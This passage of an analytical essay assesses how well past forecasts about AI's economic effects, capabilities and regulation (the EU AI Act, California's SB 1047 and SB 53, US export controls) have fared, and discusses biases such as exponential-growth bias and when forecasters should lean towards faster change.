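| Economists, if progress is rapid | Growth of 3.5% a year | After 2050 |
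| Erdil and Besiroglu | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100, if AI can replace most human labour | Any time up to 2100 |

None of these forecasts can be scored yet, and some may never be. If recessions, elections and wars move annual growth by about 1.5 points in a typical year, average growth over ten years is still uncertain by about half a point, which is more than the OECD's lower figure. Detecting an effect as small as Acemoglu's from growth figures alone would then take more than 400 years. Scoring the OECD's or Acemoglu's forecast also requires an estimate of how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The survey's forecast is easier to score because it covers growth from all causes, but a growth rate of 2.0% or 3.0% in 2030 would be weak evidence of bias in either direction.

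### Fast adoption without visible growth

The only forecast about the whole economy that can be checked so far is that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected this, and that no such effects have occurred. A forecast of no change was also correct, and people who expect AI to transform the economy by 2030 mostly agreed about 2026, so the result does little to show whose view of the economy is better.

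The same forecasters were too cautious about adoption. The share of work done with AI and AI companies' revenue both exceeded the LEAP panel's forecasts. But a forecaster could have underestimated adoption by half and still have been right that its effect would not be visible in the growth figures. If AI assists 5.7% of working hours and saves a fifth of the time in each, it saves about 1.1% of all hours worked. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.4% a year, even if people put all the saved time to productive use.

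## Laws and regulation

Forecasts about laws are harder to score than they look, because people use "regulation" to mean any of four events. Somebody proposes a bill, a legislature passes it (and in the United States a president or governor usually signs it), its duties take effect on the planned date, and an authority enforces them. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the next.

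An early example is Metaculus' *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* Its 26 forecasters gave this a 25% chance, and it resolved "yes". The measure Parliament passed in 2017 was a non-binding request that the European Commission consider a legal status for robots, and no AI system has become a legal person in the EU. The forecasters did badly on this question, but the same forecast would have done well on a question about whether EU law would make AI systems legal persons.

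Later stages, such as enforcement, need their own definitions. In a Manifold market on the first enforcement action under the EU's AI Act, a binding order to withdraw or modify a system counts, but a warning without legal force does not.

### The EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The final forecast on Metaculus' *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021) had a median of 30 May 2024, and the member states' governments approved the Act on 21 May. The error was only nine days, but Parliament had already voted in March, so little was left to predict. The crowd also put a quarter of its probability before 22 April, which suggests some forecasters had stopped updating.

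After it passed, the EU AI Act still had to be published in the EU's official journal before it could take effect. Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether this would happen before 25 May 2024. The crowd's final forecast was 16%, and publication came in July. In the last week of May, therefore, the Act counted as passed under the other platform's question but as unpublished under Good Judgment Open's, and both crowds were right.

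Forecasters were less sure about Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*. The market, which had only five traders, put the chance of a new body to oversee the AI Act at 32% in September 2024. It resolved "yes". However, the Commission had set up its AI Office at the start of that year, so the traders may have doubted only that an office inside the Commission counted as an "agency".

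The biggest surprise concerned the date when the Act's main duties would apply. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it also missed its own 2 February deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Even so, *94 Days, No Extension, 12 Models in Scope*, a blog post by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, told companies at the end of April that the August date was "locked in" because negotiators had just failed to agree on a deferral.

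Less than two months later, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a delay. According to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), Parliament intended to adopt the change formally before 2 August. If it did, the duties never applied on their original date. The blog mistakenly treated one failed meeting as the end of the negotiation. A vendor that helps companies comply also has a reason to stress deadlines. One blog post can't show what forecasters in general expected, and the crowd forecasts above cover only the Act's adoption and oversight.

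### California's two safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reports that the bill passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 9 at the end of August 2024. It then went to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had a month to sign or veto it.

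At that point Manifold traders put the chance of a veto near 50%. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, the person asking thought this was too high, because Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. Two traders betting against the bill put the chance at 80% and 60%. They argued that the base rate didn't fit this bill because Newsom had national ambitions and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, had publicly opposed it, which was very unusual for state legislation.

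A month before Governor Newsom's deadline to act on SB 1047, the crowd gave the bill too high a chance of becoming law, though the base rate of about 85% would have done worse. The market later moved toward a veto, which removed most of the error. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* then showed a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law unsigned. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

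A year later, forecasters made the opposite error on its successor, SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls it a weaker sequel, built on the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51% in January 2025, 47% in June, and 52% in mid-September, around the time the legislature passed the bill. Newsom signed it two weeks later.

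The September forecast looks too low even without hindsight, because the governor signs about 85% of bills, and this one was milder than the bill he had vetoed and drew on his own group's advice. Traders may have been influenced by the earlier veto, or the market may have received too little attention, since it attracted only 17 traders in total. By contrast, Polymarket's SB 1047 market had 519 traders and $554,000 in bets, according to Struct.

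### The attempt to stop states regulating AI

MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counts 99 AI laws passed by US states in 2024 and another 61 by May 2025. That month, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on such laws to President Trump's tax bill. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban faced "long odds" in the Senate, where procedural rules might keep it out of a budget bill.

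The proposed federal ban on state AI regulation failed because senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, not because of procedural rules, which a rewritten version had satisfied. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that supporters had by then cut the ban to five years. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* resolved "no".

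In December 2025 Trump tried another route, signing an executive order that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, and it exempts some subjects, including child safety. A forecaster who predicted only whether Congress would act could have been right and still missed the main federal move against state laws that year.

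Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. Most of the drop came from Congress having less time left to act. If the chance of passage were the same every month, 38% in November would have fallen to about 29% by March without any news. The market's deadline is still a month away.

### Chip export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to most of the world and covered the weights (the trained parameters) of the most powerful closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND, asked in *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* whether further broad controls on chips, cloud computing or model weights would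 take effect between May and December 2025.

On 9 May, with almost eight months to go, the crowd gave about a 55% chance that new controls would take effect, judging by the change shown in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The final forecast was 5%, and no such controls took effect. Early on, forecasters had expected too much new regulation.

Despite the "no", policy changed a great deal, mostly towards looser rules, which the question could not record. Days after that 55% forecast, and just before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration abandoned it and promised a replacement. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) notes that the administration had not completed the formal repeal by October. In January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its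 H200 chips to China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

The question also excluded rules aimed at a single country, which is how the United States often regulates chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) describes a rule, effective 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule expands the controls considerably, but it would probably not have counted under RAND's criteria because it targets one country.

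### Federal AI statutes

Forecasters mostly did not overestimate the chance of new federal AI laws, although the AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern about AI. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a binding AI statute before 2026. The crowd gave it about a 4% chance on 1 May 2025 and 1% at the end, and Congress passed no law that met the criteria.

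RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American specialists in three rounds in January and February 2025. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term, and RAND concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures.

The low forecasts depended on a strict definition of which laws counted. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND had said in advance that the act would not count because it regulates publication rather than AI systems. If the question had accepted any federal law with binding rules on AI content, a forecast of 4% would have been badly wrong.

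Definitions probably also explain much of the gap between two prediction markets that close at the end of 2026. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows that Kalshi put the chance of a federal law regulating AI at 32% in March. *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket put the chance of a federal AI safety bill at 13% at the end of May. The shorter time remaining would have lowered Kalshi's 32% only to about 25% by then. Kalshi's rules are broad and would count a law that merely barred chatbots from one kind of use or restricted foreign AI products.

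### Nine forecasts with known outcomes

The table lists the earliest available probability for each question that has a clear outcome. The one exception is California's 2025 law, where it uses the June forecast instead of January's, which brings the lead time closer to those of the two federal questions. The table includes no forecasts from LEAP, because Murphy and colleagues designed the panel around capabilities, adoption and effects. Two of the European questions, on Parliament's negotiating position and on rules for foundation models (large general-purpose models), come from Metaculus.

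| Event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament passes rules on AI personhood | 25% (final) | Yes |
| Parliament agrees its position on the AI Act by mid-June 2023 | 62% (same month) | Yes |
| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16% (final) | No |
| AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% (final) | Yes |
| EU announces a new AI agency by the end of 2024 | 32% (September 2024) | Yes |
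| SB 1047 becomes law | About 50% (a month before) | No |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 47% (June 2025) | Yes |
| Broad new US export controls by the end of 2025 | About 55% (May 2025) | No |
| Federal AI statute by the end of 2025 | About 4% (May 2025) | No |

The probabilities add up to 3.9 events, and five happened, a change ratio of 0.78. This is only weak evidence of status quo bias, because with unbiased forecasts five or more events would happen about 31% of the time, even if all nine questions were independent. The direction of the bias also depends on two doubtful cases, AI personhood and the new agency. Without them, the probabilities add up to 3.3 events and three happened, so the ratio rises to 1.1.

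Forecasts made at different lead times are also hard to compare, because a final forecast is much easier than one made months ahead. Only the last three questions in the table can be compared fairly, because their forecasts were made six to eight months before the same deadline. Together, those forecasts implied 1.06 expected events, and one happened.

Nine questions are too few to show a bias in either direction. If forecasters gave every bill a 30% chance and only 20% passed, it would take roughly 150 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting the error.

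Always forecasting "no new law" on these nine questions would have done worse than the crowds, with a Brier score of 0.56 compared with 0.23. Most bills fail, and most yes-or-no questions on the platforms resolve "no", but people write questions about bills that already have a serious chance, not the hundreds that die in committee. On the federal statute, though, a no-change forecast, which requires no knowledge of AI or Congress, would have been perfect.

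### Executive orders and old powers

Forecasters gave low odds to federal statutes, and by mid-September traders correctly expected SB 1047 to be vetoed, so there is little sign that crowds overestimate new laws by overlooking the obstacles to passing them. The larger problem is that the forecasting questions leave out some forms of regulation. RAND's question about federal legislation excluded executive orders and agency rules made under existing law, and Kalshi counts only bills that become law.

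Governments can pressure AI companies without passing new laws. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A forecaster who gave a federal AI law a 1% chance of passing could have been right about that and still been surprised by the subpoenas.

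State officials had given some warning. McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* describes advisories in which the attorneys general of Oregon, in December 2024, and California, in January 2025, announced that they would apply existing privacy laws to AI.

Some questions do cover these other routes. One on Metaculus asks whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. The community prediction was about 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). Forecasts for a statute by the end of 2025 were far lower, but this question also allows three more years, so the difference doesn't show how much weight forecasters gave to executive action.

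### The State of AI Report's predictions

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, ends with about ten predictions for the next year, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

Seven predictions are labeled "policy". Three were right, three were partly right and one was wrong. With half credit for the partly right ones, that is a score of 64%, compared with 57% for all subjects. But the label leaves out several predictions about governments and includes one about companies' data practices. It is more useful to separate predictions that governments would act from predictions that they would not.

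Nine predictions were that a government, politician, court or international body would do something new. The only hit was that American or British competition authorities would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. Four were partly right. The four misses included predictions that a government would block a large AI acquisition and that a politician would back biosafety-style rules for AI labs. Two other predictions were that governments would do little or soften their plans. One, that global AI governance would stay mostly voluntary, was a hit, and the other was partly right.

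This is the best sign of change bias among the forecasts of AI policy, but it isn't strong. The predictions carry no probabilities and are deliberately bold. The State of AI Report concedes that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well. If a forecaster gives nine events a 30% chance each, seeing only one or two happen is consistent with those probabilities.

Several predictions also combined two events. In October 2025, State of AI Report predicted that Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order within about two months, though the report notes that it directed lawsuits against state laws and didn't ban them. A Supreme Court ruling within a year was unlikely, since such cases usually pass through lower courts first. The report graded the prediction as partly right.

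Readers disagree with some of the self-grading, finding some grades too harsh and others too generous. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a LessWrong review, calls the five out of ten that the report gave its 2024 predictions "tough but fair", and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought the report could have claimed seven or eight. An earlier grade was generous to the 2023 edition's prediction that a generative AI company would be investigated over misuse in the 2024 US election. A year later, the grader wrote that this had not happened yet "but there's still time", and gave the prediction half credit.

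Some of the missed predictions were right but too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The 2024 edition predicted that the EU would apply the AI Act more softly than people expected. That prediction earned half credit in 2025, before the agreement to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

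## Explanations for the errors, and whether forecasters can correct them

The same people have often predicted too little change on one subject and too much on another. For example, Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters competing for money underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated compute and paper counts. An explanation that accounts for errors in only one direction is therefore incomplete.

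### Extending growth in a straight line

People tend to underestimate quantities that multiply by the same factor in every period, an error psychologists call exponential-growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, during the first wave of Covid-19. Participants estimated, without a calculator, how many infections a hypothetical country with 974 would have in 30 days. The right answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the group told that infections grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 in the group told that they doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day gives about 8,600, so the first group's median was much closer to the result of linear growth than to the right answer.

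Psychologists have a simple formula for this. If a quantity really grows as *e*^(*bx*), people answer as if it grew as

*α* × *e*^(*βbx*)

where *α* is about 1 and *β* is the share of the exponent they take into account. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* cites a 1975 study by Wagenaar and Sagaria in which *β* was typically below 0.2. At 0.2, somebody watching a thousandfold increase would expect a fourfold one. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers that much-cited study seriously flawed, so its numbers need caution. The Swiss medians correspond to milder values, about 0.39 with growth rates and 0.80 with doubling times.

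A straight-line estimate of exponential growth can also be too high at first. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%.

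If this explanation is right, AI forecasts will be too low for anything that grows exponentially, and the error will be larger for faster growth and for forecasts further ahead. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue partly fit this pattern, since many AI Digest respondents did think in multiples but chose ones that were too small.

### Why 2% to 4% can equal 10% to 20%

Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate because they can't multiply forever. A standard model of test scores shows why Todd was wrong to think of them in percentage points. In its simplest version, a system of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability *p*, where

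ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*

Equal gains in ability then add equal amounts to the logarithm of the odds. Going from 2% to 4% changes the odds from 1/49 to 1/24, which adds 0.71 to the logarithm. Going from 10% to 20% changes the odds from 1/9 to 1/4 and adds 0.81, nearly the same amount. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20.

The choice of scale makes a large difference within two years. Suppose a score has just risen from 2% to 4% in six months.

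| Time from now | Adding 2 points every six months | Doubling every six months | Equal gains in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | Impossible | 75% |

The two steps are equal only if the model is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that no scale of AI ability has a natural unit. It compares Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. This is a fair objection to claims that AI has become "twice as able", but a forecaster only needs a scale on which past scores have followed a fairly straight line.

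Straight-line thinking can't be the whole explanation, because many forecasters avoided it. In the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, even the people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 expected the FrontierMath record to rise from 2% to nearly 30% in a year. Metaculus forecasters predicting the number of papers made the opposite mistake and extended exponential growth that was about to slow. LEAP's experts did roughly the same with robotaxis. Forecasters in all three groups could use a calculator, whereas the Swiss participants were asked not to.

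### Averaging an old trend with a new one

Todd's other mistake was to average the slow trend before 2024 with the faster one after it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* suggests how much this could matter. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A forecaster who averaged the two rates would have expected 11.5 points a year, a change ratio of 0.77, compared with 0.53 for one who used only the old rate.

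Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures had clearly accelerated. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

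The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily fail to show a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that Epoch's index and METR's time horizons may share a measurement flaw, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears.

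If forecasters averaged the old trend with a new, faster one, they would have moderately underestimated progress in 2024 and 2025, with the errors shrinking as evidence for the new trend built up. This can't explain the misses on MATH in 2022, before there was a faster trend to include in the average.

It also isn't clear that Todd made a mistake. If the two trends seemed equally likely to continue, the midpoint was a sensible forecast, even though it would be too low if one trend continued and too high if the other did. Every forecast he made that way depended on which trend continued, so they would all miss together, and several of his errors may be the result of one piece of bad luck.

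### Base rates from before AI

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. It misleads when AI changes the process that produced those cases, as with the Millennium Prize Problems. The base rate since the start of the prize gave a 19% chance of another solution by the end of 2030. In his interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, Mayland preferred a longer history. That history has one solution in about 700 problem-years, which implies a 4% chance that any of the remaining six problems will be solved by then.

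A forecaster can allow for a change of process by mixing two probabilities:

*P* = *q* × *P*(with capable AI) + (1 − *q*) × *P*(without it)

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes good enough, and a 90% chance of a recognised solution if it does. With the 19% base rate, the total chance of a recognised solution is 40%, the same as Mayland's forecast. LEAP's median of about 20% implies almost no chance of capable AI if the base rate is 19%, but an 18% chance if the base rate is 4%. So a low forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster ignored AI.

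The hard part is choosing *q*. Mayland tried not to assume that what people find hard must be hard for machines. He guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it, but he could not have used the old base rate to work out by how much.

This explanation predicts large errors where AI does the work and smaller ones where AI is only the subject. Errors were large in mathematics, while a forecast about federal statutes did well by relying on how few such laws Congress passes. Spending on AI training also fits, because AI had changed how much companies were willing to spend, which made earlier budgets a poor guide. The highest growth rate that Hadshar reports from superforecasters in 2022 would multiply spending by 1.7 over five years, while Epoch AI's lowest estimate would multiply it by 4.3.

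Using old base rates can't explain overestimates, though. Anyone who had used them to forecast robotaxis or radiologists' jobs would have expected little change and been closer to the truth.

### Institutions that adapt slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an explanation for those overestimates. They divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion, each with its own speed limit, so an advance in the laboratory may take a long time to come into wide use. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers. *Lab vs. Life*, an article on the blog Second Thoughts, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that transformative effects on the economy and society "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

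In *AI Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories, which required changes to organisations and business models. He also notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which is consistent with AI saving a quarter of the time in each of those hours. The economic effect therefore looks far larger when measured by the number of users than by hours of use.

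The long delays with robotaxis fit this account, as does the continued demand for radiologists, whom law and insurance keep involved. But slow adoption doesn't by itself make forecasts of adoption too high, because forecasters can expect the delay and even overestimate it. LEAP members seem to have overestimated it for AI's share of work. Revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. The account is stronger for cars and hospitals than for software such as chatbots, which people can start paying for without waiting for a regulator or for an employer to reorganise.

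Narayanan also argues that slow adoption limits invention, because AI has already learned from the internet and must now learn by doing. Mathematics doesn't fit this argument well, because AI could practise on problems with checkable answers and reached the Millennium problems without needing most mathematicians to adopt it first. The claim about decades can't be tested yet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so a surprising laboratory result doesn't refute their view.

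### Rewards for boldness and caution

Incentives could explain why company leaders tend to name early dates, since investors and recruits like to hear them. People outside the companies may have reasons to be cautious. Todd says many readers accused him of buying into chief executives' hype in his 2025 article on artificial general intelligence, though he now thinks he underestimated progress.

Accuracy scores are meant to remove such incentives. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. Stating 30% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and stating 10% gives a worse one, 0.25. But if the event doesn't happen, which is 70% likely, the 10% forecast gets the better score. If an audience remembers only one or two forecasts, caution usually looks wise, even though it reduces accuracy over many questions.

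This explanation predicts that a group's errors will mostly run in one direction. Company leaders' forecasts fit it loosely, apart from OpenAI's cautious forecast about discoveries. Prieto's tournament doesn't fit, because it offered the same prizes for questions on which forecasters erred in opposite directions. The explanation also doesn't account for AI researchers' median date for solving a famous mathematics problem, which was about 28 years too late, because nobody scored their answers or rewarded them for sounding cautious.

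### Does knowing about a bias help?

Knowing about exponential-growth bias didn't keep the Swiss participants from showing it. In both groups, more than 80% thought most of the others had answered too low, but 90% of the group given growth rates and 67% of the group given doubling times answered too low themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that people's willingness to pay for help with the arithmetic depended little on how much it would help them.

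Presenting the numbers differently works better. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of an epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers greatly underestimated it when the graphs used ordinary scales. They came much closer with logarithmic scales, which show steady multiplication as a straight line, and were roughly right for the slowest epidemic. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reduced the bias by presenting a falling series instead of a rising one. Giving people more data points didn't help.

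A fixed correction can make forecasts worse. For the fast epidemic, the median answer from the Swiss participants who saw doubling times was too low by a factor of 3.9. For a slower epidemic, the same group's median was 15,000, close to the true figure of about 13,000. Multiplying that median by 3.9 would have raised it to about 58,000.

Todd believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that. His forecast of six hours for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 looks better than the LEAP medians of about three and a half hours. But in late 2025 he forecast only 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, less than half the score AI had reached by the end of that year. Either he made the correction very late in the year or he didn't apply it to that question.

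Todd may have overcorrected when he forecast $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for all of it, their revenue would have to double about every four months from July's $100 billion. The required growth is somewhat lower because other companies count too. Todd also notes that revenue could miss his forecast and still fall within his stated range.

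In 2026, before METR had published its measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the model's other results to estimate a time horizon of around six hours at 80% success. METR then reported just over three hours, but Todd had warned that the apparent acceleration might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have used unusually large amounts of computing power and so brought later progress forward.

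### The P versus NP market

A much faster correction followed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) describes a panic on social media that AI would settle the question and break the encryption that protects banks. An answer would threaten encryption only if it were yes and came with a practical method for solving such problems.

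Within a week of the proof, traders raised the market's probability of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price. He was more critical of the prices for other dates. The 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days seemed too high to him, and the odds for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed too low.

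Raising a probability from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. To justify this, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP is about to be solved as if it isn't, and one proof about prime numbers is probably not such strong evidence.

The new price looks less strange given the recent rate of progress. If 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months, and the others are solved at the same rate, each has about a 57% chance of being solved by the end of 2027. At that rate, the chance of a solution within 37 days is 7% or 8%, half the market's figure. Both estimates are probably too high for P versus NP, since easier problems tend to be solved first. OpenAI's attempt on all six remaining Millennium problems in September had produced only one solution.

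The prices also implied about a 13% chance per month until January and about 4% per month afterwards. That drop makes sense if traders suspected somebody already had a proof, but not if they had only raised their opinion of AI. EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) reported on 27 November that the problem was still unresolved. The market may yet be right, and even if the problem is not resolved by 2028, that would not prove 50% was unreasonable.

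### Whether to lean towards faster change

The argument for raising today's forecasts is that forecasters have kept underestimating AI even after earlier surprises, including at least three times in mathematics. Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration even when he recognised the new trend. According to Globaia's summary of METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months and thought there was a significant risk that progress would speed up again. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

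The argument against correcting forecasts for past errors is that forecasters have already adjusted. Suppose they predicted half the actual change last year, and this year their forecasts are only 10% too low. Doubling this year's forecasts to correct for last year's error would make them 80% too high. The direction of error can also look different a few years later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written the year after ChatGPT appeared, judged the 2016 survey of AI researchers "just right" overall. In 2025, the *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts to later dates, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

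How large an adjustment past errors justify depends on how many independent errors there are. A standard formula is

adjustment = *m* × *n* / (*n* + *s*² / *τ*²)

Here *m* is the average past error, *n* the number of independent errors, *s* the typical size of random error on one question, and *τ* the size of lasting bias that seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose forecasters predicted half the actual growth on average, an error of one doubling, with *s* at one doubling and *τ* at half a doubling. Forty independent questions would justify raising the next forecast by 88%. If the forty were so closely related that they counted as two, they would justify raising it by only 26%. Much of the recent record reflects a single speed-up in AI progress, so it supports an increase closer to 26% than to 88%. Even 26% is too much if *m* comes from forecasts made before people updated their expectations.

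Any remaining bias is probably larger in forecasts for distant dates. LEAP's superforecasters, for example, expected the growth of time horizons to slow sharply after December 2026. Someone who thinks they are still too cautious could accept their forecast for that month and assume faster growth afterward. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success around September 2027.
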